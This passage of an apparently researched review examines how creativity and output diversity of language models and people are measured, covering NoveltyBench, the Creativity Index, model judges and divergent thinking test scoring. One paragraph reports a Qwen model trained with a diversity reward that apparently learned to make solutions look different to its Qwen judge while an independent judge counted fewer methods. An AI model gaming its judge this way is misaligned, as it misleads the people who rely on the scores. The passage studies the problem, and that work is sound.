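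To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each gave eight answers to the same prompts, but with less variety than the people. Telling the models to give novel answers barely increased the variety. When the researchers left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the people. The low counts therefore measure what these models do when they can't see their earlier answers, not the most variety they can produce.

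There is little evidence on newer models, but the original measurement seems repeatable. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* page reports a December 2025 run of GPT-4o mini with a distinct count of 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the original paper. NoveltyBench's own online leaderboard lists counts exactly 1 higher than the paper's for all 20 models, but the new run is consistent with the paper's count for GPT-4o mini.

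### A classifier that is right 79% of the time

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 held-out test pairs. An appendix to the paper says 71%, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports 79%. *I've Seen How This Goes* objects that a new diversity metric's agreement with NoveltyBench's labels might only show that two models agree.

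That is a good reason not to use the benchmark's labels to validate other metrics. It matters less for the benchmark's own results, because the classifier was trained on human labels and has a known error rate. It is also unclear how much better a classifier could do, since people disagree too. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 80% of their pairs of mathematical solutions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* trained a newer classifier on the same human labels and reached 78%. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when simply asked whether two answers were equivalent.

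Errors of this size could still distort the counts a lot. Suppose the classifier were wrong about 21% of pairs, independently and regardless of the answers' content. Ten equivalent answers would then form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about 5.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below this range and Llama 3.2 1B above it, so the classifier must make fewer mistakes when answers are nearly identical or have nothing in common. Small differences between models with mid-range scores deserve more caution.

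Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect judge, because functional equivalence doesn't always divide answers into separate groups. "Use the brick to hold a door open or weigh down papers" might be equivalent to both "hold a door open" and "weigh down papers", but those two aren't equivalent to each other. The program can find one group or two, depending on the order of the answers and which ones it happens to compare. Inspect Evals also lets users change the classifier's cut-off, and a higher cut-off merges more answers and lowers the count.

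A judge's count becomes less trustworthy if developers train a model to increase it. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematical problems and rewarded it for using methods that another Qwen model judged to be different. They then had GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, count the methods in 16 correct solutions per problem. It counted an average of 2.30 methods for the original model and 1.79 after ordinary training for correct answers, but only 1.43 to 1.50 after training with the diversity reward. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different to the Qwen judge.

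### More samples, more ideas

The number of distinct ideas also depends on how many answers the researcher collects. If a model gives idea *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the chance that the idea never appears in *k* answers is (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected number of distinct ideas is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>]

This can only rise as *k* rises. Suppose one model has two ideas and gives each half the time, while another gives one idea 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time.

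| Answers collected | Two equally common ideas | One common idea and ten rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 7.34 |

A fair comparison uses the same number of answers from each model. Researchers usually fix this number, such as ten per prompt in NoveltyBench or 16 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). But the number they choose can change the ranking. In this example, the first model looks more varied with 3 answers, the two are almost equal with 10, and the second is far ahead with 100. The right number depends on the use. Someone who wants a few quick suggestions will rarely see the second model's rare ideas, while a company that sorts through hundreds of generated product names will see most of those ideas.

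If researchers already have different numbers of answers from each model, they can use rarefaction, a method from ecology that estimates how many groups a smaller random sample would have contained. Suppose there are *N* answers, of which *N*<sub>*i*</sub> belong to group *i*. The expected number of groups in a random subset of *m* answers is

Σ [1 − C(*N* − *N*<sub>*i*</sub>, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)]

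where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Imagine that 20 answers from one model include 14 doorstops and six other ideas that appear once each, for a total of seven ideas. A random ten of these answers must include a doorstop, and each of the six other ideas has a 50% chance of being included, so the expected count is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. If another model gave five ideas in ten answers, it did better at the same sample size, despite having the lower total.

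Rarefaction can estimate the number of distinct ideas only for samples smaller than the one collected. It can estimate how many ideas ten of the 20 answers would have contained, but not how many the model would have given in 200.

The Vendi score also depends on sample size, because it can never exceed the number of responses. For the model with two equally common ideas, the score averages 1.50 with two answers and 1.75 with four if the ideas are unrelated, and it approaches 2 as the sample grows. Mean pairwise distance averages 0.5 for that model at every sample size, and extra answers only make the estimate more precise. Researchers with different numbers of answers from each model can therefore compare mean distances directly, as long as they use the same encoder and prompts, but they need to bring Vendi scores and distinct counts to a common sample size first.

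## Whether the scores agree with readers' judgments of creativity

Readers may find every answer in a set dull even if the set has a high Vendi score and contains many distinct ideas. Researchers can test whether a score reflects creativity by comparing it with people's judgments of the texts. They have mostly done this with scores for single texts, including scores that measure how rarely a text's phrases occur in a large collection of other writing.

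### Rarity in a corpus

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text someone could piece together from phrases already on the web. It starts with a minimum length, *L*, and a corpus, which is a large collection of existing texts. The *L*-uniqueness of a text is the share of its words that don't belong to any run of *L* or more words found in the corpus. Researchers then add up the values for a range of lengths, often from 5 to 12:

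Creativity Index = Σ *L*-uniqueness

For example, the ten-word sentence "Use the brick to hold the door open for penguins" might share the run "to hold the door open for" with the corpus, and no other run of five or more words. Those six words count as borrowed at *L* = 5 and *L* = 6, so the *L*-uniqueness is 0.4. From *L* = 7 upwards no run matches, so the *L*-uniqueness is 1. The index is 2 × 0.4 + 6 × 1, or 6.8 out of a possible 8.

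The original study used RedPajama, a corpus of 900 million web documents. The researchers compared professional writers and historical figures with five models or model families of the time, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The humans' index was higher than the models' by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

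Rarity in a corpus is different from variety in a set. The four household cures for hiccups, for example, were varied but common. The Creativity Index measures something different from both, because it mostly compares wording. A model could get a high index by recommending an old cure, such as holding your breath, in a sentence nobody had written before.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches in a second version of the measure. Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. They suggest that this training teaches models a preferred style, which would affect form more than content.

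They offer the index as an objective alternative to human ratings, and support it by comparing groups of writers. Classic literature scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction, for example, though they note that older English is harder to find on the web. They also used the index to detect machine-written text, and it outperformed a specially trained detector in five of six domains. The six included news articles and mathematical proofs as well as novels and poems. If the index separates people's proofs from models' proofs, the difference it measures may have little to do with creativity.

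Newer models can also score too high, because they may repeat phrases from text written after the corpus was collected, and these count as original. The researchers therefore compared GPT-4's output with text generated by other models instead of with RedPajama.

### What professional writers marked as creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested corpus novelty against the judgments of 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and summarised each in a sentence. Two open models, OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B, each wrote 25 passages from these summaries in the style of the original authors. The researchers chose these models because their training data is public and could serve as the corpus.

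The researchers split the passages into short expressions at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of them, chosen because they contained word sequences that the corpus lacked. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if the answer was yes to all three. This follows the standard definition of creativity, with appropriateness divided into two parts. The writers could also mark creative expressions that the researchers hadn't highlighted. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of the highlighted expressions, including those from a small follow-up with newer models.

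The novelty score was a form of perplexity, or average unpredictability, based on how often each word follows the preceding words in the corpus. It gave some indication of creativity, as the odds that a writer judged an expression creative rose by a factor of 1.96 for each standard deviation of novelty. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical human-written passage has about a 4% chance of being judged creative at average novelty, 7% at one standard deviation above it and 12% at two.

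Novelty is still a poor way to pick out creative expressions. The writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter to be not creative about 91% of the time. They rejected GPT-5's highly novel "the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" because it didn't fit its context. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as vivid and foreboding, although its word sequences are common. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had below-average novelty.

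The 91% should be compared with about 72% rather than with zero, because creative expressions are rare. The writers called an expression novel in only 7% of their ratings. If 7% of all expressions were creative and a perfect score put every one of them in the top quarter, 72% of that quarter would still be uncreative.

The writers also seem to have disagreed a lot about which expressions were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement (kappa) of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but their version of kappa treats yes and no as equally likely by chance. By a rough calculation, writers who each picked 7% of expressions at random would have reached 0.74. If the writers disagreed, no score could agree with all of them. Counting an expression as creative when any writer said so lowers the 91% to 79%.

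In human-written passages, more novel expressions made sense in context as often as less novel ones, but in passages by OLMo and especially OLMo-2, the more novel expressions made sense less often. A person who writes an unusual phrase has usually chosen it to fit the story, while these models may have produced theirs by chance during sampling. A researcher who compares people with models on corpus novelty alone could therefore mistake the models' errors for creativity.

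In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote five passages each. The odds that a writer found one of their expressions creative were about half the odds for a human expression, a ratio similar to that for the OLMo models. More novel expressions again seemed to fit their context less well, but the sample was too small to be sure.

### Ratings of whole stories

A story can be creative without containing a striking phrase, so scores that agree with readers about expressions may not agree with them about whole stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had volunteers rate 200 complete short stories. People had posted 100 of them on Reddit in reply to writing prompts. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote the other 100 in reply to different prompts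 from the same forum. Without knowing who had written each story, the volunteers rated it from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality, surprise and elaboration.

The researchers compared these ratings with seven automatic scores, and most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at most 0.11 with any other quality. Perplexity tended to be lower in stories that readers found effective (−0.23). The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because they were less coherent.

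These ratings are noisy. The 115 volunteers gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Noise lowers correlations, but it can't explain much of this result. Even if only half the variation in the creativity ratings were reliable, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.07 to only 0.10.

Translation may matter more. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, so many of them probably read the Italian versions. The Creativity Index compares a story with a mostly English corpus, but someone reading the Italian version can't notice that a phrase is rare in English if its translation is ordinary Italian. The study is therefore a stronger test of scores that depend on plot and meaning than of those that depend on exact wording.

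The study's two diversity metrics both measure diversity within a single story. One is expectation-adjusted distinct, computed on the story's words, and the other is the average embedding distance between its sentences. Neither compares different stories by the same model. The weak correlations are a good reason not to treat a varied vocabulary as a sign of a creative story, but they don't show whether a model that writes ten different stories is more creative than one that writes the same story ten times. Testing that would require a different experiment, in which people judge whole sets of responses.

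### Scores that work in one domain and fail in another

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of score on film plots, practical problems and research papers. For each domain, the researchers assembled a creative and an uncreative group of texts and checked whether their scores differed. The table gives the average scores, with the creative group first. Grammatical templates are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in the collection, so creative texts should contain fewer of them.

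| Groups compared | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template | Score from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model-written film plots | 0.72, 0.53 | 7.0, 7.4 | 77%, 97% | 2.69, 2.02 |
| Unconventional and conventional solutions | 0.76, 0.75 | 14.0, 14.1 | 39%, 32% | 3.02, 2.60 |
| Accepted and rejected research papers | 0.71, 0.71 | 8.6, 8.5 | 55%, 63% | 2.84, 2.85 |

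The Creativity Index differs by about three standard deviations between the two groups of film plots, but barely differs in the other domains. Templates are less common in the creative group for plots and papers, but more common for practical solutions. Perplexity hardly differs between the groups in any domain.

The index also depends on the range of lengths. (This study averages the values of *L*-uniqueness instead of adding them, so the maximum is 1.) The gap between human and model-written plots is 0.19 with lengths from 5 to 7 but 0.09 with lengths from 5 to 11, because most long runs of words are unique no matter who writes them. The human plots score higher with both ranges, but a reader can't judge the size of a gap without knowing the range.

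How much we can learn about creativity from these results depends on how the researchers grouped the plots. They counted all 150 model-written plots as uncreative because an earlier study had found that models' plots had less varied story arcs and worse pacing. Annotators then compared 100 pairs and found the human plot more creative in 88 of them, so the labels mostly match their judgments. But because people wrote all the plots in the creative group and models wrote all the others, a score could separate the groups by detecting machine-written text, even if it had nothing to do with creativity. The Creativity Index is known to be good at detecting such text. The researchers had also left out well-known films, which they say probably raised the index for the human plots.

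For the practical problems, models wrote the conventional solutions, and the researchers rephrased both groups of solutions in a consistent style. This removed most of the differences that the Creativity Index can detect, so the index was almost certain to fail. The failure is still informative because using an object in an unusual way is a good example of a creative idea, and the index can't detect such an idea when the wording is ordinary.

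The research papers were submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and the researchers used acceptance as a proxy for creativity. They matched accepted and rejected papers on their reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, hoping that the remaining difference would be in how much each paper contributed. But a paper can make an important contribution without being very original, and reviewers can reject an original paper for weak results. The reviewers also read whole papers, while the researchers computed the automatic scores on introductions. The lack of a difference in automatic scores between accepted and rejected papers is therefore weak evidence against any of the scores.

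To check the labels in every domain, annotators picked the more creative item in 30 pairs from each. Their choices agreed with the labels 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they agreed on plots as often here as in the larger comparison, they agreed on solutions and papers only about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also had a model extract five core concepts from each text, and scored the text by the average distance between the concepts' embeddings. On 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts per domain, the score was slightly higher for human plots (0.447 against 0.421), the same for creative and uncreative solutions, and slightly lower for accepted papers. Like the diversity scores for short stories, it measures variety within one text. An original idea can involve five closely related concepts, so there was no strong reason to expect the score to distinguish creative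 texts from uncreative ones.

### Novel compared with what?

These results may be mixed because "novelty" refers to several different things. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models released between December 2023 and April 2025 on eight tasks, including alternative uses, short stories, programming and mathematics. It sorted 17 scores into quality, novelty and diversity, and calculated how well a model's result on one score predicted its result on another.

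Models that did well on one quality score usually did well on the others, and the same was true of diversity. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with other scores, including other novelty scores. Hou and colleagues argue that this is because novelty is always measured against something, and each task uses a different comparison. The Creativity Index compares a text with the web, the programming task compares a solution with people's solutions, and the alternative uses task compares a use with ordinary ones.

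The correlations are across only 17 models, so chance could easily produce one as large as 0.4 in either direction. The weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that two kinds of novelty are unrelated, but they make it risky to treat one novelty score as a measure of novelty in general.

One of the negative correlations has a simpler cause. In the programming task, novelty is the share of techniques in a model's code that no human solution used. Broken code often lacks the standard techniques, so it gets a high novelty score, and Hou and colleagues note that nonsense would get a perfect one. The mathematics task avoids this by counting a solution as novel only if it is correct.

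The study also shows why researchers should report novelty and diversity separately. OLMo-2 7B ranked 7th of the 17 models on diversity but 16th on novelty, so its answers were varied but conventional. Hou and colleagues define diversity as breadth across a model's outputs, but most of their diversity scores measure variety within a single output, such as the distance between nouns in one list or the repetition of words in one story. Their results therefore don't show whether models whose outputs differ more from each other also produce more novel outputs.

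### Language models as judges

Formulas can't measure whether an unusual phrase makes sense, but a language model might be able to. Researchers increasingly give a model the text and a definition of creativity and ask for a rating. This is inexpensive, and in principle the rating can reflect plot, context and appropriateness as well as wording.

Saakyan and colleagues tested several models on the task their professional writers had done. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that a writer had also made with the share of the writers' choices that the model found. When shown a few examples, GPT-5 scored 41 at finding novel expressions, compared with about 10 for random choices. It was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, scoring about 14, compared with 2 for random choices. Formulas also fail at this second task.

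They then had GPT-5 count novel expressions in pairs of passages that expert writers had compared. The experts tended to prefer the passage with more of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between two passages raised the odds of a preference by a factor of 1.88, compared with 1.66 for the Creativity Index. The paper presents this as an advantage for GPT-5, but the gap is small, and adding either score to a prediction based on the other gave no statistically significant improvement.

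Each of those pairs also consisted of a person's imitation of a famous author and a model's. If the experts tended to prefer the human version, a score that only distinguished human from machine writing could still predict their choices. When ordinary users chose between two model-written passages, GPT-5's novelty counts predicted the choices less well, with odds rising by a factor of 1.24. That might be because neither passage was written by a person, or because ordinary users care less about novelty than experts do.

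The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, did much worse. It gave all 100 model-written stories 5 out of 5 for creativity, so it couldn't help identify the most creative of the five models. It gave the human-written stories an average of 4.90. The volunteers' averages were 3.27 for the model-written stories and 3.16 for the human-written ones, a difference small enough to be chance. On the human-written stories, the judge's creativity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the volunteers', and its surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.01.

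Lu, Liu and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges gave inconsistent verdicts. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge each of 20 practical solutions three times, and it gave the same verdict all three times for only 40% of them. Asking whether a solution was unconventional, instead of whether it was conventional, produced contradictory verdicts about 20% of the time. On research papers, judges' ratings of contribution had a correlation of at most 0.234 with reviewers' ratings.

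They also report that the judge sorted film plots with 51% accuracy, little better than guessing, but this result partly reflects a strict cut-off. They counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Three of the 150 human plots passed, and none of the model-written ones did. The judge's average scores in the table separate the two groups more clearly, at 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for model-written ones. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge would have scored a random human plot above a random model-written one about three times in four. A judge that gives low scores can still rank texts well, and researchers often need only the ranking.

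Model judges look better in some other studies, especially when their agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with one another. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an earlier result on the Alternative Uses Task, in which a model's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings, compared with 0.39 between people. On a more complex task with several steps, it cites a correlation of only 0.31 between a model and people. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared only ten pairs of machine-written research reports. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases.

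A judge whose ratings are close to people's average opinion can agree with them more than they agree with each other, because each person also has quirks that the others don't share. Such a judge is a reasonable substitute for one more rater, but it isn't necessarily accurate. Experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and their average opinion may be a poor guide to which report was better.

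*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the mixed evidence. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity. When the researchers averaged the models' ratings, only 17 standards counted as important. Novelty ranked highest, and most standards about social context, such as fashionability and brand, did not count as important.

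The models then rated 1,103 ideas that people had proposed for two workplace problems and for saving water. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.50 with the average ratings of three trained human raters. The two models with the broadest standards had the highest individual correlations (0.52 and 0.49), and the two with the narrowest had the lowest (0.41 each). Because there were only six models, this pattern could have other causes, such as general ability.

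In a further experiment with 1,195 people and 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, information about a product's social and market context significantly changed people's creativity ratings but hardly changed the models'. This is a weakness if a company wants the ratings to predict how customers will react, because customers respond to reputation, but it may be an advantage if a researcher wants to know whether the idea itself is original.

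Hou and colleagues took more care than most to validate their judges. For each subjective score, they checked that human annotators agreed moderately with one another, then tested whether the judge matched the other annotators about as closely as each annotator did. They dropped scores that failed, including originality on questions adapted from a well-known creativity test, because the annotators didn't agree enough about it. The remaining scores are more trustworthy, but this procedure tends to remove the aspects of creativity that people find hardest to judge. For most tasks, the annotators were computer science researchers rather than experts on creativity.

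The researchers noticed that their judges gave higher scores to longer answers and failed to penalise answers that repeated one idea with superficial changes. They reduced both problems by removing greetings, formatting and padding before the judges saw the answers. Without such a precaution, a judge could credit a model with two ideas for listing "hold down a page" and "weigh down a letter" as separate uses for a brick, just as distinct-n does.

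## Quantity, rarity and instructions in divergent thinking tests

People taking a divergent thinking test decide how many ideas to write down, and this number affects almost every score. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether and how to separate the originality of people's ideas from the number they list.

### One point for each unique idea

Much of the dispute concerns uniqueness scoring, which goes back to Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan's 1965 study of children. As Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009) describe it in *A snapshot of creativity*, the scorer compares every idea with everyone else's, gives one point to each idea that only one person had, and adds up each person's points. The scorer has to judge whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same idea, and whether to reward an answer like "You know, that thing that hangs on a tree trunk", which is unique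 but incomprehensible.

Adding up the points favours long lists. Suppose one student lists four uses for a brick and another lists twelve.

| | Ideas | Unique ideas | Total points | Average per idea | Average of best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second student | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second student has more points, although a smaller share of his ideas are unique. Averaging puts the first student ahead, but it penalises people for writing down ordinary ideas. The first student could have raised her average to 1 by leaving out two of her ideas. If only each student's best two ideas count, the students tie.

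Uniqueness also depends on how many people take the test. If 1% of people would give a certain use and a student gives it, the chance that none of 19 other people does is 0.99<sup>19</sup>, or 83%. With 219 other people, it is 11%.

| Share of people who would give the idea | Chance it is unique among 20 people | Among 100 | Among 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 83% | 37% | 11% |
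| 0.1% | 98% | 91% | 80% |

A student can therefore lose points just because the researcher tested more people. In a small sample, fairly common ideas often count as unique.

### Why random points would seem to work

The number of unique ideas correlates strongly with the total number of ideas. Silvia and his co-authors cite a reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's data that found a correlation of 0.89 between the two after allowing for measurement error. In the large sample used to set norms for the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used battery, the typical correlation between originality and the number of ideas was 0.88.

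Silvia and colleagues note that researchers pointed out this problem soon after the 1965 study, and that Dennis Hocevar's 1979 work gave further evidence that the two scores are hard to separate.

Even points given at random would produce a high correlation, because everyone's total grows with the length of the list. Suppose a scorer gives each idea a random whole number of points from 1 to 5, averaging 3. A student with four ideas can expect about 12 points, and one with twelve about 36. Luck typically changes these totals by only three to five points, so it rarely reverses the order.

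The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *m* and *s*² be the mean and variance of the points for one idea, and let *M* and *V* be the mean and variance of the number of ideas per person. If two scorers independently give every idea random points, the correlation between their totals is

*m*²*V* / (*m*²*V* + *s*²*M*)

Two scorers could give each idea a random whole number of points from 1 to 5, without reading it, and add up each student's points. The points for each idea would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If students average eight ideas with a standard deviation of four, the correlation between the two scorers' totals is (9 × 16) / (9 × 16 + 2 × 8), or 0.90, so the scorers would appear to agree very well.

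The same reasoning may explain the Torrance figure. The Torrance tests score originality leniently, giving a point to any idea that doesn't count as unoriginal. If 70% of ideas earned a point no matter who wrote them, and lists varied in length as above, originality scores would correlate 0.91 with ideational fluency. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore about what you would expect even if everyone's ideas were equally original. People may still differ in originality, but a total of this kind is a poor way to find out whether they do.

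### How many people it takes to know that an idea is rare

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by estimating what share of people give each idea, then averaging the rarity of each person's ideas. But the estimates are poor in samples of the usual size. *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests* (Forthmann, Paek and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed data from 202 people who had listed uses for a paper clip, a rubbish bag and a rope. Merging answers that differed only in irrelevant details left 900 different ideas.

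They then estimated how reliably the data distinguished common ideas from rare ones. Their measure is

reliability = 1 − average squared error of the estimates / variance of the estimates

For the paper clip, reliability was 1 − 0.32/0.95, or 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect estimates. The researchers also drew smaller samples from the same data to see how much reliability depends on the number of people.

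| People in the sample | Paper clip | Rubbish bag | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| About 200 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By extrapolation, a reliability of 0.80 would require 300 to 400 people, but some studies of divergent thinking have had only 30. Reliability was lowest for the rubbish bag because people thought of a wider range of uses for it, so there were fewer answers per idea.

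Estimates were least reliable for ideas that only one person gave, with a reliability of about 0.5 even in the full sample. Forthmann and colleagues point out that this makes the scores of the most original people the least trustworthy. However, these figures are for single ideas, and some of the error should cancel out when a person's score combines several ideas or tasks.

Uniqueness scoring therefore needs a large sample to identify rare ideas, but a large sample leaves few unique ideas to reward. A fixed threshold, such as a point for any idea given by fewer than 5% of people, partly avoids this problem. An idea that 1% of people would give should pass in any large sample. But in a sample of 20, each person is 5%, so no idea can pass.

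### Rating each person's two best ideas

In 2008, Paul Silvia and colleagues proposed a method in which people choose their own two best ideas and raters judge how creative those ideas are, without using rarity counts. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* gives the example of someone who picks a flowerpot and a tool for measuring a room. Only the ratings of those two uses enter the score, so people are scored on two ideas whether they list five or twenty.

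A longer list could still raise these scores, since the best two of twelve ideas will usually be better than the best two of four. But in their data, the scores' correlations with ideational fluency were modest and occasionally negative.

Their main study tested 226 psychology students at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. The students had three minutes each to list creative uses for a brick and a knife, then circled their two best ideas for each object. Three research assistants rated all the roughly 3,200 ideas from 1 to 5, with instructions to look for ones that were uncommon, remote from everyday uses, and clever. The raters read the ideas in alphabetical order, so they couldn't tell who had written an idea, how many others that person had listed, or whether the person had circled it.

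To check whether the scores were valid, the researchers compared them with students' personality and choice of degree. Students who were one standard deviation higher in openness to experience scored 0.58 standard deviations higher in creativity, and those who were one standard deviation more conscientious scored 0.46 lower. Five personality traits together accounted for 48% of the variation in creativity. Arts students scored 1.66 standard deviations higher than other students.

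These effects are large for psychology, but the estimates are imprecise. Only 20 students (about 9%) were taking arts degrees, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.83 to 2.50. The analysis also corrects for disagreement between raters and differences between the two tasks, so the raw scores would show weaker relationships.

Silvia and colleagues later had new raters give each whole list from the same answer sheets a single "snapshot" rating, which took 1,356 ratings instead of 9,672. The pattern was the same, but personality accounted for only 16% of the variation. The new raters could also see how long each list was, which the original method had hidden.

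### What the critics said

In *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, one of six commentaries published with the 2008 study, John Baer (2008) questions whether there is a general creative ability to measure. In his own research, people who wrote creative poems were not especially likely to do creative work of other kinds, and the small relationship he found tended to disappear once he controlled for IQ. He argues that if creativity is specific to each field, no scoring method can make a general test of it valid.

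Baer also objects that the research assistants who served as raters were not experts and that the researchers gave them criteria to follow. In the consensual assessment technique, an established method, experts in a field independently judge a set of works by their own standards. Novices may agree with one another and still be wrong, just as the general public may agree on which films deserve awards while film directors agree on different ones.

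Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, reply that they never meant to use that technique, and ask who would count as an expert in uses for a brick. They add that if their raters were poor, better ones should produce even larger effects. This is right if the raters' errors were random, but raters who shared a taste for artistic answers, for example, could have exaggerated the difference between arts students and others.

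Baer suspects something similar, that the scores measure something related to an interest in the arts. He points out that using arts degrees as the test of creativity classifies a student of art history as creative and a student of mathematics as not. The study provides slight evidence against his suspicion, because a questionnaire about knowledge of the arts did not significantly predict the scores when the analysis also included the students' degrees. Baer proposed a more informative check, in which students would write stories or make collages and experts would rate them.

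He raises another problem that is harder to answer. When people choose their own best ideas, their scores depend on how well they judge ideas as well as how well they produce them. A student who has a brilliant idea but doesn't circle it gets no credit. This may be acceptable in a test of creativity, since creative people presumably need good judgment, but it makes the score a less pure measure of divergent thinking.

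Kyung Hee Kim defended the Torrance tests, arguing that they already overcome many of the problems. Silvia and colleagues agree that the tests have some advantages, including instructions to be creative and a standard for originality that doesn't change with sample size. But they say nobody would accept a correlation near 0.90 as evidence that two scores measure different things. Some Torrance drawing tests control the number of responses, but scores on the drawing and verbal tests correlate only 0.36, so the strengths of one can't make up for the weaknesses of the other.

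Mark Runco preferred thresholds such as 5% or 10%, and argued that originality scores contain reliable information even after researchers control for ideational fluency. Silvia and his co-authors reply that a correlation of 0.90 leaves too little information to analyse, and that the effects in earlier studies were mostly small or medium. They also doubt that thresholds solve the sample-size problem, because longer lists have more chances to include a rare idea. This is a good objection to adding up points, but it is unrelated to sample size.

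The rejoinder ends with its authors' doubts about their own approach. They suspect that divergent thinking matters mainly for beginners, because experts rely on knowledge and strategies specific to their field. They think it probably deserves only one more chance as a measure of creativity.

### Two ideas, three ideas or all of them

Scoring only a person's best ideas discards information. A fluke rating changes an average of two ratings far more than an average of ten. In *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!*, Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty describe a 2013 study by Mathias Benedek and colleagues that measured this effect on six tasks. Reliability was 0.87 when the score averaged all of a person's ideas, but below 0.60 when it used only the best one.

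Scoring more of a person's ideas does not always give a better measure of creativity. Benedek's team found that scores agreed best with other measures of creativity when they used about three top ideas. *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, a later study of 300 people, found that scores needed at least three ideas to be reasonably reliable. Snapshot ratings and scores based on the three best ideas agreed most closely with creative behaviour, self-image and openness. Adding a person's weaker ideas makes a score more reliable, but the score may then measure something less interesting, such as how readily the person writes down whatever comes to mind.

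Forthmann and colleagues propose a way to use all the ideas without letting the weak ones lower the score. They rank each person's ideas from best to worst and fit a line to the ratings:

expected rating = *θ* + *γR*

Here *R* is 0 for the best idea, 1 for the second best and so on, *θ* is the estimated quality of the person's best idea, and *γ* is how steeply the ratings fall. The full model also accounts for task difficulty. If someone's other ideas are all mediocre, a single very high rating is more likely to be a fluke, so the model lowers the estimate. In two datasets, the model made scores for the best one or two ideas more precise than a plain average of all ideas could be.

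### Quantity as part of creative ability

The discussion so far has treated ideational fluency as a contaminant, but E. Paul Torrance, who devised the Torrance tests, argued that creative people can produce a lot of ideas, so a good test should find a high correlation between quantity and originality. Silvia and colleagues call this argument "an admission of psychometric defeat". That seems too quick, because the scoring method makes the correlation high whether or not Torrance was right, so a high correlation is not evidence for or against his view.

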